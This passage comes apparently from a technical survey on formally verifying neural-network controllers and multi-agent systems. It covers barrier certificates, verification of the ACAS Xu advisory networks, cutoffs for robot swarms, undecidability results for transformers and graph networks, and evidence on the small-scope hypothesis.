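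The requirement that B never increase can be too strict, so Wooding, Zhang and colleagues relax it in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*. They let B rise by at most ε in a single step, provided that after k steps it is no higher than it was before them. If B starts at 0, k is 3 and ε is 0.1, the values may go 0, 0.1, 0.2 and back to 0. B can rise at most k − 1 times before it must return to its starting value or lower, so every unsafe state must have a value above (k − 1)ε, which is 0.2 here. For k = 1 these are the ordinary conditions. A larger k allows more functions to serve as certificates, but the verifier has to follow the loop for k steps.

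A Lyapunov function V instead shows that the state approaches a target, such as a drone's hovering position. V is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every step until the state reaches the target. If V and the loop are continuous and the region V ≤ c is bounded, every run that starts in the region stays in it and approaches the target.

The controller that halves x at every step has the Lyapunov function V(x) = x², since each step reduces x² to x²/4. The inequality x²/4 ≤ x² covers all steps, while separate bounds on x and the controller's output grew looser with every step.

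### Proposing, checking and retraining

A common way to find a certificate is to train a neural network as B. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the procedure, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A learner trains a candidate on sample states, and a verifier searches the whole state space for a state that violates one of the conditions. The learner adds any such state to its samples and trains again. The tool FOSSIL, by Abate and colleagues, uses this procedure to find barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions.

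For the robot, the learner might propose B = x − 1. The verifier returns (1, 0.5), where B is 0 but rises to 0.5 in the next step. The learner might then try B = x + 2y − 1, and the verifier returns (2, −1), an unsafe state where B is −1. No linear function of x and y works, because its boundary would have to be a vertical line to exclude all the unsafe states, and a robot with positive speed can cross any vertical line. A network with a single ReLU can compute max(x − 1, y), because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

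The training doesn't have to be reliable, because the guarantee comes from the verifier's final check. Wooding and colleagues train with a penalty for each violated condition and add small margins, so that a candidate may pass even if training doesn't remove every penalty. But the loop of training and checking may never end, and stopping it doesn't tell us whether the system is safe, since another kind of function might have worked.

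Wooding and colleagues derive the equations of motion from one recorded run and a list of terms that may appear in them. Suppose the next state is ax + bx² with unknown a and b. Each recorded step gives one equation for a and b, so two suitable steps determine both. In general, the run needs at least as many steps as the list has terms. The proof depends on exact measurements and a complete list. If the real system has an x³ term that the list omits, the certificate is for the wrong equations.

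### Larger certificates, few state variables

SMT solvers slow down quickly as the certificate grows. Vertovec and colleagues replace them with the kind of bound propagation that network verifiers use. Their systems move in continuous time, and their sign convention is reversed, so B is at least 0 in the region that the state must not leave. For every state in the region, some action must keep B from falling too fast. In the simplest version, B may fall at a rate of at most B per second, so it may fall by at most 2 per second at B = 2 and may not fall at all at B = 0.

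B's rate of change is the product of its gradient and the equations of motion, and ordinary bound propagation handles neither gradients nor products. Vertovec and colleagues therefore compute the gradient layer by layer and bound each product with a standard inequality. If a is at least a₀ and b is at least b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, which gives

ab ≥ a₀b + b₀a − a₀b₀.

The right-hand side is linear in a and b. The method works with smooth activation functions as well as ReLUs, and in experiments it verified larger networks than SMT-based methods could. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the region into smaller pieces, which takes much more computation with each additional state variable.

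Two benchmarks at the 2026 competition for network verifiers contain certificates of this kind. Ladner and colleagues describe one of them, cersyve, as covering control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. A verifier has to show that the certificate's region satisfies the safety constraint and that the loop can't leave that region. The designers provide two certificates for each task, one from initial training and one after further tuning. Tools proved half of the instances and refuted the other half. This would be expected if tuning repaired each certificate, but the published totals don't show which certificates passed.

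The other benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, tests whether a Lyapunov function decreases for a quadrotor with six state variables. Each instance covers only a random ring of states, c₁ < V < c₂, so a proof for one ring does not establish stability in the whole region. Two tools solved every instance within time limits that averaged less than half a minute. A controller that receives camera images would need far more than the six variables that describe a drone moving in a vertical plane.

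*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) checks the certificate while the system runs instead of checking it over the whole state space in advance. A monitor predicts which region the system will enter next and checks the certificate only there. In a case study on a satellite rendezvous, the monitor detected violations with little extra computation. Checking only the predicted regions reduces the work but gives up the advance guarantee for all time.

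### Reusing a safety proof from control theory

For some systems, engineers have already proved which actions are safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) transfers such proofs to learned controllers. Differential dynamic logic is used to reason about programs that mix discrete decisions with differential equations. It can prove that a system stays safe for unlimited time, even if its equations have no closed-form solution.

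The starting point is a control envelope, a rule for which actions are allowed in each state. In a simplified example, a car approaches another at v metres per second and can reduce this closing speed by 5 metres per second every second. It needs v²/10 metres to stop closing in, or 10 metres at v = 10. The controller decides every 0.1 seconds. At v = 10, the car may keep its speed if the gap is 12 metres, because 11 metres will remain at the next decision. If the gap is 10.5 metres, the car has to brake, because keeping its speed would leave only 9.5. Every allowed action preserves the inductive invariant that the gap is greater than v²/10.

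The network may output any action within the envelope, for example to save fuel or keep passengers comfortable. The verifier then has to answer one query, whether the network outputs a forbidden action in any state in the invariant. If it never does, the closed loop is safe for all time. The query contains one copy of the network and no equations of motion. Daggitt and colleagues divided the work in the same way for the car in a crosswind, but their network had to satisfy a linear inequality. The constraint here is nonlinear because braking distances grow with the square of the speed, and most network verifiers accept only linear constraints.

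Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic. It encloses each curve between straight segments, divides the inputs into regions and sends a linear query for each region to an ordinary network verifier. Because of the approximation, a reported counterexample may be false. Mosaic checks it by holding the set of active ReLUs fixed at that point, which makes the network a linear function. An exact solver can then check the original curved constraint with only the network's inputs as variables. For their largest case study, a simpler translation could produce up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

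That case study concerns eight networks that output advisories to climb or descend to avoid an intruder aircraft. The previous advisory determines which network is used. Each network has 270 ReLUs. The check covered intruders in level flight, with height differences of up to 8,000 feet and 6 to 40 seconds until a possible collision. Following earlier work, it left out "clear of conflict" advisories.

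| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Regions with counterexamples | Time to first counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none | |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none | |
| Descend, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 2 min |
| Climb, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 5 min |
| Strengthen descent, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 58 min |
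| Strengthen climb, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 22 min |
| Strengthen descent, 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 83 min |
| Strengthen climb, 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 32 min |

In one counterexample, the aircraft is climbing as advised when the network changes the advisory to descend, and the aircraft nearly collides with the intruder six seconds later. The two safe networks don't make the system safe, because any of the other six may give the next advisory. Even those two had counterexamples when the intruder could also climb or descend.

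For adaptive cruise control, the tool proved networks safe or listed all their counterexamples in 47 to 300 seconds. In a third case study, a network steered a Zeppelin through random gusts. The network performed very well on average, but the check showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the state space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

The method depends on an envelope that someone has already proved safe, and on the assumptions in that proof. In the cruise control example, the proof assumes that the car ahead drives at a constant speed. A forbidden action doesn't always lead to an accident, because the envelope may be stricter than necessary or the loop may never reach the state where the controller would take that action. Teuber and colleagues report that comparable methods for unlimited time had not handled networks with more than 30 ReLUs or similar units. Their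 own largest networks have 270, which is still small.

### Dividing the state space into cells

Another way to get a usable completeness threshold is to divide the state space into finitely many cells and draw an arrow from one cell to another if some state in the first can move to some state in the second. If no path leads from a starting cell to an unsafe one, the loop is safe for all time. With N cells, the search needs at most N − 1 steps.

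Two cells are enough to show that the system s → (s + 1)/2, starting at 0, never exceeds 1. A step takes the cell from 0 to 0.5 into the range from 0.5 to 0.75, and the cell from 0.5 to 1 into the range from 0.75 to 1, so no arrow leads to a value above 1. Badly placed cells cause false alarms. If the second cell runs from 0.6 to 1.2, for example, it contains unsafe values that the system never reaches, and we have to split it. Dividing each of six state variables into 100 intervals produces a trillion cells.

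To draw the arrows, a tool needs to know every command the controller might give within a cell. If the controller's input is rounded, the network receives the same input throughout the cell and gives a single command, so the tool can run the network once per cell and needs no network verifier. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran applied this idea to the neural networks that compress the large table of advisories in an early version of ACAS Xu. They searched backwards from collisions for states that could lead to them. They assumed perfect sensors, a pilot who follows advisories at once and an intruder that flies straight. Even under these assumptions, after refining the cells they found collisions that also occur without rounding, so the original networks are unsafe.

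A proof that relies on rounding would be less conclusive. Teuber and colleagues object that rounding means analysing a substitute for the real system. For example, the small network with a fault between the grid points outputs 1 at every whole number but −1 at 3.5, so it looks safe if we round its input to whole numbers. The proof is valid for a vehicle that rounds its sensor readings before passing them to the network. Otherwise, engineers must account for every input in each grid cell, for example with a network verifier.

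### Agents that remember earlier observations

Some controllers are recurrent networks, which pass a list of numbers from each step to the next as memory. The same observation can then lead to different actions, so an invariant has to cover the memory as well as the environment. Hosseini and colleagues verify such controllers against linear temporal logic, whose formulas combine operators such as "always", "eventually", "until" and "at the next step". Their setting allows several agents to act at once and the environment to react in more than one way.

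They prove that the decidability results for controllers without memory carry over. If the agents and the environment are piecewise linear, the problem is decidable for formulas with a fixed time limit, because such a formula is a finite combination of statements of the form "after i steps, this linear inequality holds". Without a time limit it is undecidable, so Hosseini and colleagues use three methods that can each settle some cases:

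| Method | Prove "always" | Refute "always" | Prove "eventually" | Refute "eventually" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out k steps | no | yes | yes | no |
| Searching for a run that returns to an earlier state | no | no | no | yes |
| Searching for an inductive invariant | yes | no | no | yes |

A "yes" means that the method may succeed but isn't guaranteed to. An invariant can refute "the robot eventually arrives" by showing that the robot always stays away from its destination.

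Their method looks for invariants with two searches run at the same time. The first computes the set of states reachable from the starting states at each step, until a set contains nothing new, as in the case of the braking vehicle. The second starts from all possible states and computes where they can be after one step, two steps and so on. If all of them are safe after t steps, only the first t steps from the real starting states remain to be checked. This second search works well for systems that settle quickly from any state. If neither search succeeds within the chosen number of steps, the answer is "unknown".

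The test case was a cart that has to balance a pole forever, keeping the pole's angle below a given limit and the cart within 1 unit of the centre. The angle limits were 4.5, 6, 9 and 18 degrees. A network with two recurrent layers of 16 units passed all four checks in 5 to 12 seconds each. One with a single layer of 16 units failed all four within 3 seconds. For a single layer of 32 units, the algorithm found an invariant for 4.5 degrees in 41 seconds but timed out after 10,000 seconds for 6 and 18 degrees. The 4.5-degree invariant also covers those two limits, because a pole that stays within 4.5 degrees stays within 6 and 18.

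In these proofs, the cart starts exactly at the centre with the pole upright. This makes them easier in one respect than proofs for the ARCH-COMP cart and pole problem, which starts from a box of states. Hosseini and colleagues also replace the sines and cosines in the equations of motion with linear pieces, so the proofs apply to the real equations only if the analysis accounts for the approximation error.

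A second test checked whether a pendulum with an uncertain starting position eventually swings close to upright, searching up to 20 steps. For the largest of three networks, three of the four checks timed out. Large problems can also be slow to check when the number of steps is limited. Checking the angle of a simulated lunar lander after ten steps took 7 to 9 minutes, compared with 23 to 37 minutes for the researchers' earlier method. An older method that unrolls the recurrent network into an ordinary one timed out from the sixth step on.

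## Unbounded numbers of agents, objects and inputs

A proof that covers all time may still cover only a fixed number of agents, such as three pedestrians. The same problem arises in warehouses, where the number of robots can change from one hour to the next. In parameterised verification, the engineer describes one agent as a template, and S(n) is the system with n identical copies of it in a shared environment. The method tries to prove at once that S(n) satisfies the specification for every n.

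### When a few agents can stand for all

A cutoff is a number c such that, if the specification holds in all systems with up to c agents, it holds for any number of agents. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) describes a class of systems in which the cutoff is the number of agents that the specification quantifies over.

In their example, each robot moves along its own track, starting at position 0 and advancing one position per round until it halts. Its sensor can be off by one, and it halts as soon as the sensor reads 3 or more. One specification, that no robot leaves the region from 2 to 4 after entering it, concerns one robot at a time and so has a cutoff of 1. Another says that whenever a robot halts, it knows that every other robot is in that region. The cutoff is then 2, because the specification relates two robots.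 A model checker verified the two-robot system in under 0.1 seconds, and the result holds for every number of robots. Checking 90 robots directly did not finish within an hour.

To see why two robots are enough, suppose two robots in a fleet of 90 violate the specification. We can delete the other 88, because the two can move without them, so the violation also occurs with two robots. Conversely, if two robots violate the specification, we can add 88 that copy the first robot move for move. An idle robot would block the joint step that ends each round, because all robots take part in it, but a copy is ready for that step whenever the first robot is. The original two then behave as before.

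The copying takes extra moves, so the truth of a specification that uses the operator "at the next step" could depend on the number of robots. Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore exclude this operator.

No cutoff like this exists once agents can count each other. Suppose any number of robots line up at a single charger, and each robot tracks its place in the line. The specification "no robot is ever in place 11" concerns one robot at a time. It holds for up to ten robots and fails for eleven. Since we could replace 11 with any number, no single cutoff works for all specifications about one robot. Each specification has its own cutoff, but finding it may be as hard as verifying the system.

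Checking a specification for every number of robots is undecidable in general, a result that Kouvaros and Lomuscio credit to Apt and Kozen (1986). A row of n robots that each see their neighbours can simulate a Turing machine on n tape cells, with each robot storing one symbol. A machine that halts uses only finitely many cells, so a long enough row can reproduce its run. The specification "no robot ever enters the halting state" therefore holds for every n exactly when the machine never halts. Methods such as Lisitsa's finite structures can still settle many individual systems.

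### A fault that two robots do not show

In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) found a swarm that meets its specification with two robots but violates it with any larger number. The robots follow the alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep a swarm together. A robot is connected if enough others are within range of its wireless sensor. A connected robot drives straight. If it loses its connection, it turns around and drives until it is connected again, then turns left or right at random. The specification requires every robot to be connected infinitely often.

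The researchers checked this on a 5 × 5 grid whose edges wrap around and on which two nearby robots count as connected. With three robots, two may start out driving east together while the third drives west. The pair stays connected and keeps driving east. The third robot loses its connection, turns around and drives east at the same speed, so it never catches up.

To extend this result to larger swarms, they used an abstraction that keeps the robots named in the specification and replaces the others with a single abstract agent. The abstract agent records which states are occupied, but not by how many robots. If the specification holds in this abstract system, it holds for every larger swarm. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, because the abstract system may do things that no real swarm can. The tool then searches for a real swarm that reproduces the abstract system's behaviour closely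 enough to give a cutoff. The search may never end, but here it took about nine minutes and gave a cutoff of 3. Since the specification fails for three robots, it fails for every larger number.

### Agents with neural perception

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends this approach to agents that perceive their environment through a neural network. All agents start in the same state and act at the same time. After each round, an agent updates its private state using its own action, the environment's action and the set of actions that the agents performed. The network then maps the agent's state and the environment's state to a percept, and ordinary rules determine which actions this percept allows.

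The important restriction is that agents observe only which actions are being taken. For example, every agent can react to someone standing guard, but none can tell who is on guard or how many guards there are. Adding an agent that copies an existing one therefore changes nothing the others can observe, so a larger group can do whatever a smaller one can.

For a specification about m agents, the method keeps those m and replaces the rest with a "zero-one agent". For each possible state, the zero-one agent records 1 if at least one agent is in it and 0 otherwise. If a state allows two actions, the zero-one agent can perform either or both. A real group can perform both only if at least two agents are in that state, and these agents may have to split up again in later steps. A real group may therefore need more agents to imitate the zero-one agent for more steps. Kouvaros and colleagues prove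 that for any fixed number of steps, some finite group is large enough.

This leads to two procedures:

- If the specification must hold whatever the agents do, check the abstract system and the real system with exactly m agents. The specification holds for every number from m upwards if and only if it holds in both.
- If the specification requires only that some run exists, find the smallest group that can imitate the abstract system for the required number of steps. Then check every group size from m up to that one.

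Specifications can cover only a fixed number of steps, since verifying neural agents over unlimited time is already undecidable for a single agent.

The experiment used a game in which a colony needs guards. An agent starts with 3 points of health, can have at most 4, and dies at 0. An agent loses 2 points when it guards. Resting restores 1 point if someone else is guarding, but if nobody guards, everyone loses 3. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of four ReLUs by letting four copies play together. The network takes an agent's health as input and determines whether the agent volunteers to guard. A volunteer may still choose to rest.

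They first asked whether any two agents can both survive k steps, given suitable choices. For k = 2 this holds for every colony of two or more, and the check took 0.09 seconds. For k = 3, 4 and 5 it fails for two agents but holds for three or more, because three agents who take turns each lose 2 points and regain 2 in every cycle. Two agents who take turns have 2 points each after two steps, so at least one expires in the third. For k = 5, checking two agents took 61 seconds and checking three took 133 seconds. Checking six agents directly timed out after an hour for k = 4 and k = 5.

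They also checked whether the agents survive no matter what they choose to do. This property fails after a single step, because all the volunteers may decide to rest. The zero-one agent made these checks slower. The longest check that finished took 37 minutes, and others timed out.

The network in this experiment has only one input, which takes five values, so a short table could replace it. The experiment shows that the method can handle any number of agents, but it is not a hard test of neural perception. The restriction on what agents can observe also excludes many real systems, such as a robot that has to count whether two others are already holding a crate before it helps lift it.

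### Searching over all agents at once

Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020), in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid cutoffs. They store the agents' states in arrays, so that loc[j] is the location of agent j, and describe the unsafe states of systems of every size with one formula that begins with "there exist agents". Like the method Lisitsa used for comparison, their method works backwards. It starts with the set of unsafe states, and each round adds the states that can lead to one already in the set. If a round adds nothing new and the set contains no starting state, the system is safe for any number of agents.

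Suppose that any number of trains share a tunnel. A train may enter only when the light is green. Entering turns the light red and leaving turns it green again. At the start, all trains are outside and the light is green. The search goes like this:

1. The unsafe states are those with at least two trains in the tunnel.
2. A train can enter and cause this only if the light is green, at least one train is inside and another is outside. The search adds these states.
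3. The light can be green with a train inside only if another train has just left, which means that at least two trains were inside before. The set already contains those states, so the search ends.

None of these states is a starting state, so two trains never meet in the tunnel, however many there are. Felli and colleagues verified a more complicated version, with priority trains and ordinary trains, in 6.7 seconds. In another example, where robots attack a position defended by a cannon, their tool took 2.7 seconds to find a run in which attackers get through. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of templates. A version with four kinds of attacking robot took 4 million calls to the SMT solver.

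The search is guaranteed to end if any agent may do nothing in a round and every condition compares an agent's variables only with constants. A condition can therefore require robots 1 and 2 to both be at dock A, but it can't require them to be in the same place except by listing the possible docks, which works if there are finitely many. Roughly, conditions of this kind only require minimum numbers of agents in certain states. In any infinite list of such requirements, some later one is at least as strict as an earlier one and so adds nothing, which means the search eventually runs out of new requirements.

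If every agent that can act must act, the method needs rules that begin with "for all agents". It handles these rules only approximately, which lets agents drop out of a run for no reason. A "safe" answer is still correct, but an "unsafe" answer may be a false alarm.

This method can prove safety for unlimited time, unlike the method for the guarding game. But it handles only safety specifications, and its agents have finitely many states and no neural networks.

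### Inputs with no fixed size

A vehicle's controller may receive a list of pedestrians of any length. The ReLU networks that verifiers usually check have a fixed number of inputs, but several common architectures can take a variable number. For these, researchers study the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether the network accepts at least one input of any size. If we combine the network and the negated specification into one network that accepts exactly the violating inputs, showing that this network accepts nothing proves the specification for inputs of every size.

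A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or detected objects. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position information from other positions, with weights that the network computes. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that satisfiability is undecidable for transformers whose attention averages over the positions with the highest score.

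The proof uses a tiling problem, which asks whether square tiles of given types can fill a triangle of some size, subject to rules about which types may be neighbours and beginning and ending with prescribed tiles. No algorithm answers this for every set of tiles. Such a triangle can be written as a sequence, row by row, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. The neighbour of a tile in row r that lies in the next row is then r places further along the sequence. Attention can look up that position, so a transformer with four layers can check a triangle of any size. The transformer accepts at least one sequence exactly when a valid triangle exists. The result still holds if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

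Practical transformers use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) describes a recent result that verification is also undecidable for these transformers if precision is finite but unbounded.

Controllers that write out their reasoning before they act are even harder to check. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers with such a chain of thought can carry out any computation. If the reasoning has no length limit, no algorithm can decide in general whether such a controller ever reaches a particular decision, even for one fixed input.

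State-space models process a sequence one token at a time and keep a fixed list of numbers as memory. With h for the memory and x for the current token, each layer computes

hₜ = A(xₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ).

Alsmann and Lange (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* that satisfiability is undecidable here as well. Two of the numbers in the memory can serve as unbounded counters, and a machine with two such counters can simulate any computer.

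Graph networks take a set of objects and the links between them, such as pedestrians and who is walking near whom. For each object, each layer sums the messages from its neighbours. Some networks also sum messages from all objects, which is called global readout. *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (Sälzer, 2026) surveys known results. With exact arithmetic, satisfiability is undecidable if a layer can combine both kinds of sum. If layers sum only over neighbours, it is decidable when the network's functions level off at 1. For such networks with ordinary ReLUs, *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists the problem as decidable for one-way links and undecidable for two-way links.

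### What finite precision changes

Real controllers compute with a fixed number of bits, which makes all of these problems decidable. The table shows how hard they are, and its last column gives the difficulty as a function of the largest input size allowed. NEXPTIME is like NP but allows exponentially long evidence, and EXPSPACE is like PSPACE but allows an exponential amount of memory.

| Network | Exact arithmetic | Fixed precision | Inputs up to a given size |
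|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, averaging over the best matches | undecidable | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard in some settings | NP-complete |
| Transformer, attending to a single best match | EXPSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete | in NP |
| State-space model with diagonal A | undecidable | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Graph network, neighbours only, levelling off at 1 | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | in NP |
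| Graph network with global readout | undecidable | NEXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |

State-space models are the simplest example of why finite precision helps. If the memory holds 16 numbers of 8 bits each, its 128 bits can be in at most 2¹²⁸ states. As with the shortest violating run of a finite loop, we can cut out any stretch that returns the memory to an earlier state, so the shortest accepted sequence has at most 2¹²⁸ tokens. Like a small-model bound, this makes the search finite. But 2¹²⁸ is about 3 × 10³⁸, and practical models have far more than 16 numbers in memory.

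Sälzer and colleagues use a similar argument for transformers with fixed precision. Attention can distinguish only finitely many weighted averages, so a long enough sequence contains a stretch that we can remove without changing the output. The length of this stretch must be a multiple of the period of the network's position codes, so that the remaining tokens keep their codes. The resulting bound on sequence length is exponential in the size of the network, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME. If the position codes are arbitrary, the problem is still decidable but NEXPTIME-hard. NEXPTIME-hard problems, unlike NP-complete ones, are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm.

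Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the shortest accepted input can be even longer. In their transformers, each position attends to a single best match, which can be the nearest earlier one. This is enough for a small network to check a counter. It can accept only inputs that contain 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, by comparing each number with the one before it. With n-bit numbers, the shortest accepted input contains 2ⁿ of them. The researchers then use these numbers to label the cells of a second counter with 2ⁿ bits, and require the input to list every value of that counter. For n = 10, the second counter has 1,024 bits and takes about 10³⁰⁸ values, while the size of the network grows only polynomially with n.

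These inputs are longer than Sälzer and colleagues' bound because the two kinds of transformer differ. In a network with periodic position codes that cannot pick out the nearest match, a token cannot find its predecessor in a long sequence. Bergsträßer and colleagues' result also holds for exact arithmetic, since attention that copies a single entry never produces sums that grow with the input. They suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot encode large counters, because these might be easier to verify.

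*Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) proves that global readout raises the complexity of verifying fixed-precision graph networks from PSPACE-complete to NEXPTIME-complete. Sälzer proves that verification is NEXPTIME-hard even if each object has at most three neighbours, provided that the input labels can be fractions with unlimited digits. GPT-6 Astra proposed the idea for this second proof.

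In that proof, a label stores two configurations of a Turing machine, the first and last of a stretch of its run. The object at the top of a tree stores the start and end of the whole run, its two children each store the start and end of one half, and so on down to single steps. The only check needed at each object is that its children's halves fit together. About ten levels are enough to check a run of 1,000 steps, and each further level doubles the length of run that can be checked.

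These results are for the worst case, and a particular controller may be much easier to verify. But none of the bounds gives a size at which an ordinary search could stop. In practice, engineers set a scope, here a maximum input size, which makes the problem no harder than NP.

### From three pedestrians to thirty

A vehicle that passes every check with three pedestrians can still fail with four. The earlier vehicle, which covers 10 metres in a step, has to brake whenever someone standing ahead is less than 12 metres away. Suppose its sensor is exact and has a range of 40 metres, and its network brakes if the average distance to all detected pedestrians is at most 31 metres. With three pedestrians, one of them closer than 12 metres, the average is below (12 + 40 + 40)/3 = 30.7 metres, so the vehicle brakes. With one pedestrian at 5 metres and three at 40, the average is 31.25 metres, so the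 vehicle doesn't brake and hits the nearest pedestrian.

A check with three pedestrians can cover thirty if the controller's command at each step depends on at most two of them, for example the nearest on the left and the nearest on the right. Ordinary code can select these two before the network runs, which also gives the network a fixed number of inputs. We also need to assume that other pedestrians don't affect how a pedestrian can move or how accurately the sensor measures that pedestrian's position.

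The check should use an inductive invariant that relates the vehicle to one pedestrian at a time, such as "the gap to this pedestrian is longer than the stopping distance". Suppose that among thirty pedestrians, the invariant holds for everyone before a step and fails for pedestrian p afterwards. If we delete everyone except p and the two pedestrians on whom the command depended, those two are still the nearest on their sides, so the vehicle does the same thing and the invariant still fails for p. Every counterexample with thirty pedestrians therefore contains one with at most three. If a solver finds no counterexample with up to three pedestrians, and the invariant holds for each pedestrian at the start, the vehicle is safe among any number of pedestrians for all time.

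Without the invariant, three pedestrians are not enough. The command may depend on two different pedestrians at every step, so a violation after ten steps could involve 21 of them.

The assumption about movement fails if people push each other into the road. The environment model can allow for this by letting every pedestrian walk in any direction up to some top speed, whatever the others do. The assumption about the sensor is harder to justify, since people in a crowd hide each other from view. We would also have to keep everyone who blocks the sensor's view of a pedestrian we need, so three pedestrians would no longer be enough.

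## How often small cases reveal the faults

Most specifications have no known cutoff or small-model bound, so engineers choose a size that is practical to check. They rely on the small-scope hypothesis, that most faults have a small counterexample. Daniel Jackson, who created Alloy, reasoned that a fault arises because a design mishandles some shape, and that this shape usually fits into a small instance. In the right-of-way example, the shape was a cycle. If fifty vehicles lock up the junction, some three of them always form a cycle, so checking three vehicles is enough to find the fault.

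In *Larger scope to make sure?*, a discussion on an Alloy forum, a newcomer quotes the common advice that if three to five elements of each type reveal no counterexample, one is highly unlikely to exist. The newcomer finds these numbers surprisingly low. Another user replies that larger scopes produce too many combinations, and that small scopes are enough for many designs. Only experiments can show how often small scopes are enough.

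### Faults planted in working programs

In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures* (2003), Marinov, Andoni and colleagues tested ten Java programs that maintain search trees, heaps, lists and similar structures. One tool made 200 to 300 faulty versions of each program through small edits, such as replacing < with <= or one variable with another. Another tool generated every valid input up to a chosen size, leaving out copies that differ only in names. It generated 41,300 inputs to test adding and removing elements in search trees of up to seven nodes. A test caught a fault if the edited program gave a different output from the original, broke the data structure, or failed to finish.

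Tests with at most five or seven elements, depending on the program, caught more than 90% of the faults in eight of the ten programs and about 89% in the other two. Some of the faults they missed were edits that didn't change what the program does, so no test could have caught them. But in five of the programs, tests of the largest size caught faults that tests of the next smaller size had missed.

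One of these faults appears only with a tree shape that requires at least five nodes. To remove an element from a search tree, the program may have to walk down a branch, one node per pass through a loop. The faulty version jumps back to the same node on every pass. This makes no difference in trees of up to four nodes, where the loop runs at most once. In a tree with five nodes, the loop can need to run twice, and then the faulty version never stops. Tests on trees of up to four nodes can execute every line of the removal code, so full code coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests are large enough.

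Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012), in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, ran a similar experiment on 20 answer-set programs. An answer-set program is a list of logical rules, and a solver computes the sets of facts that fit them. The scope is the number of different constants in the input. The table shows the results for five of the programs.

| Problem | Planted faults caught, with the scope in brackets |
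|---|---|
| Reachability in a graph | 25% (1), 96% (2), 100% (3) |
| Knight's tour | 0% (5), 77% (6), 78% (7) |
| Solitaire | 0% (2), 4% (4), 96% (6), 97% (8) |
| Labyrinth | 6% (6), 7% (7), 94% (8) |
| Sokoban | 4% (2), 6% (3), 60% (4), 60% (5), 84% (6), 84% (7), 94% (8) |

Small scopes caught most of the faults, but a scope slightly too small could miss nearly all of them. It is also risky to stop when a larger scope reveals nothing new. In the Sokoban results, going from six constants to seven caught no further faults, but going to eight did. Seven constants allow only about 49,000 inputs, compared with 37,000 for six and almost 17 million for eight.

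Oetsch and colleagues suggest starting with a scope equal to the number of constants in the program plus the largest number of different variables in any one rule. Their programs needed a larger scope than this, but only by a few constants. They also prove that no method can decide for every program whether a given scope is sufficient, even when programs are limited to a simple class of rules without negation. First-order logic likewise has no general small-model bound.

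Testing was easier in both experiments than it usually is, because the faults were small edits and the correct program was available for comparison. An engineer with a new design has no correct version to compare against, so a test reveals a fault only if the specification rules out the wrong output.

### A sixth node and a fifth moment

Faults that designers made by accident are better evidence. Chord, a protocol published in 2001, lets the computers in a peer-to-peer network find one another. Each computer, or node, has a number and keeps a list of the next r nodes around a ring. The designers claimed that the protocol was provably correct, but Zave (2016) explains in *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces* that modelling it in Alloy had shown that none of the seven properties listed as invariants was invariant.

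One of Chord's faults can occur with only three nodes. Suppose each node keeps a list of two successors (r = 2), and node 48 starts the network alone. Nodes 62 and 37 join, and each fills both places in its list with 48. If 48 then fails, the other two can't find each other.

Other faults needed more nodes. While Zave was developing a corrected version with r = 2, going from five nodes to six exposed many new counterexamples. Going to seven or more nodes, or raising r to 3, exposed no others. Zave checked the final version for up to nine nodes and r up to 3, and considers these limits more than adequate.

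The numbers alone would be weak grounds for this confidence, since the Sokoban tests also found nothing new at one size and then more faults at the next. But Zave also gives an informal proof, for networks of any size, that r + 1 nodes that no list skips are enough to keep the whole ring in order. This helps to explain why small networks revealed the faults. Zave says the Alloy checks were necessary for finding the proof, because they showed which claims were worth trying to prove.

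A search can also miss a fault because it covers too few moments. Macedo and Cunha (2016), in *Alloy meets TLA+*, study a hotel whose door locks have no connection to the front desk. A lock accepts its current key and the next one in its series, and it rejects an old key only after someone has used a newer one. Suppose guest A checks in, checks out and keeps the key. Guest B then checks in, but A opens the door before B gets there. This sequence has four events, and so five moments, counting the start. A search limited to four moments finds nothing, which Macedo and Cunha say gives the user "a false sense of safety".

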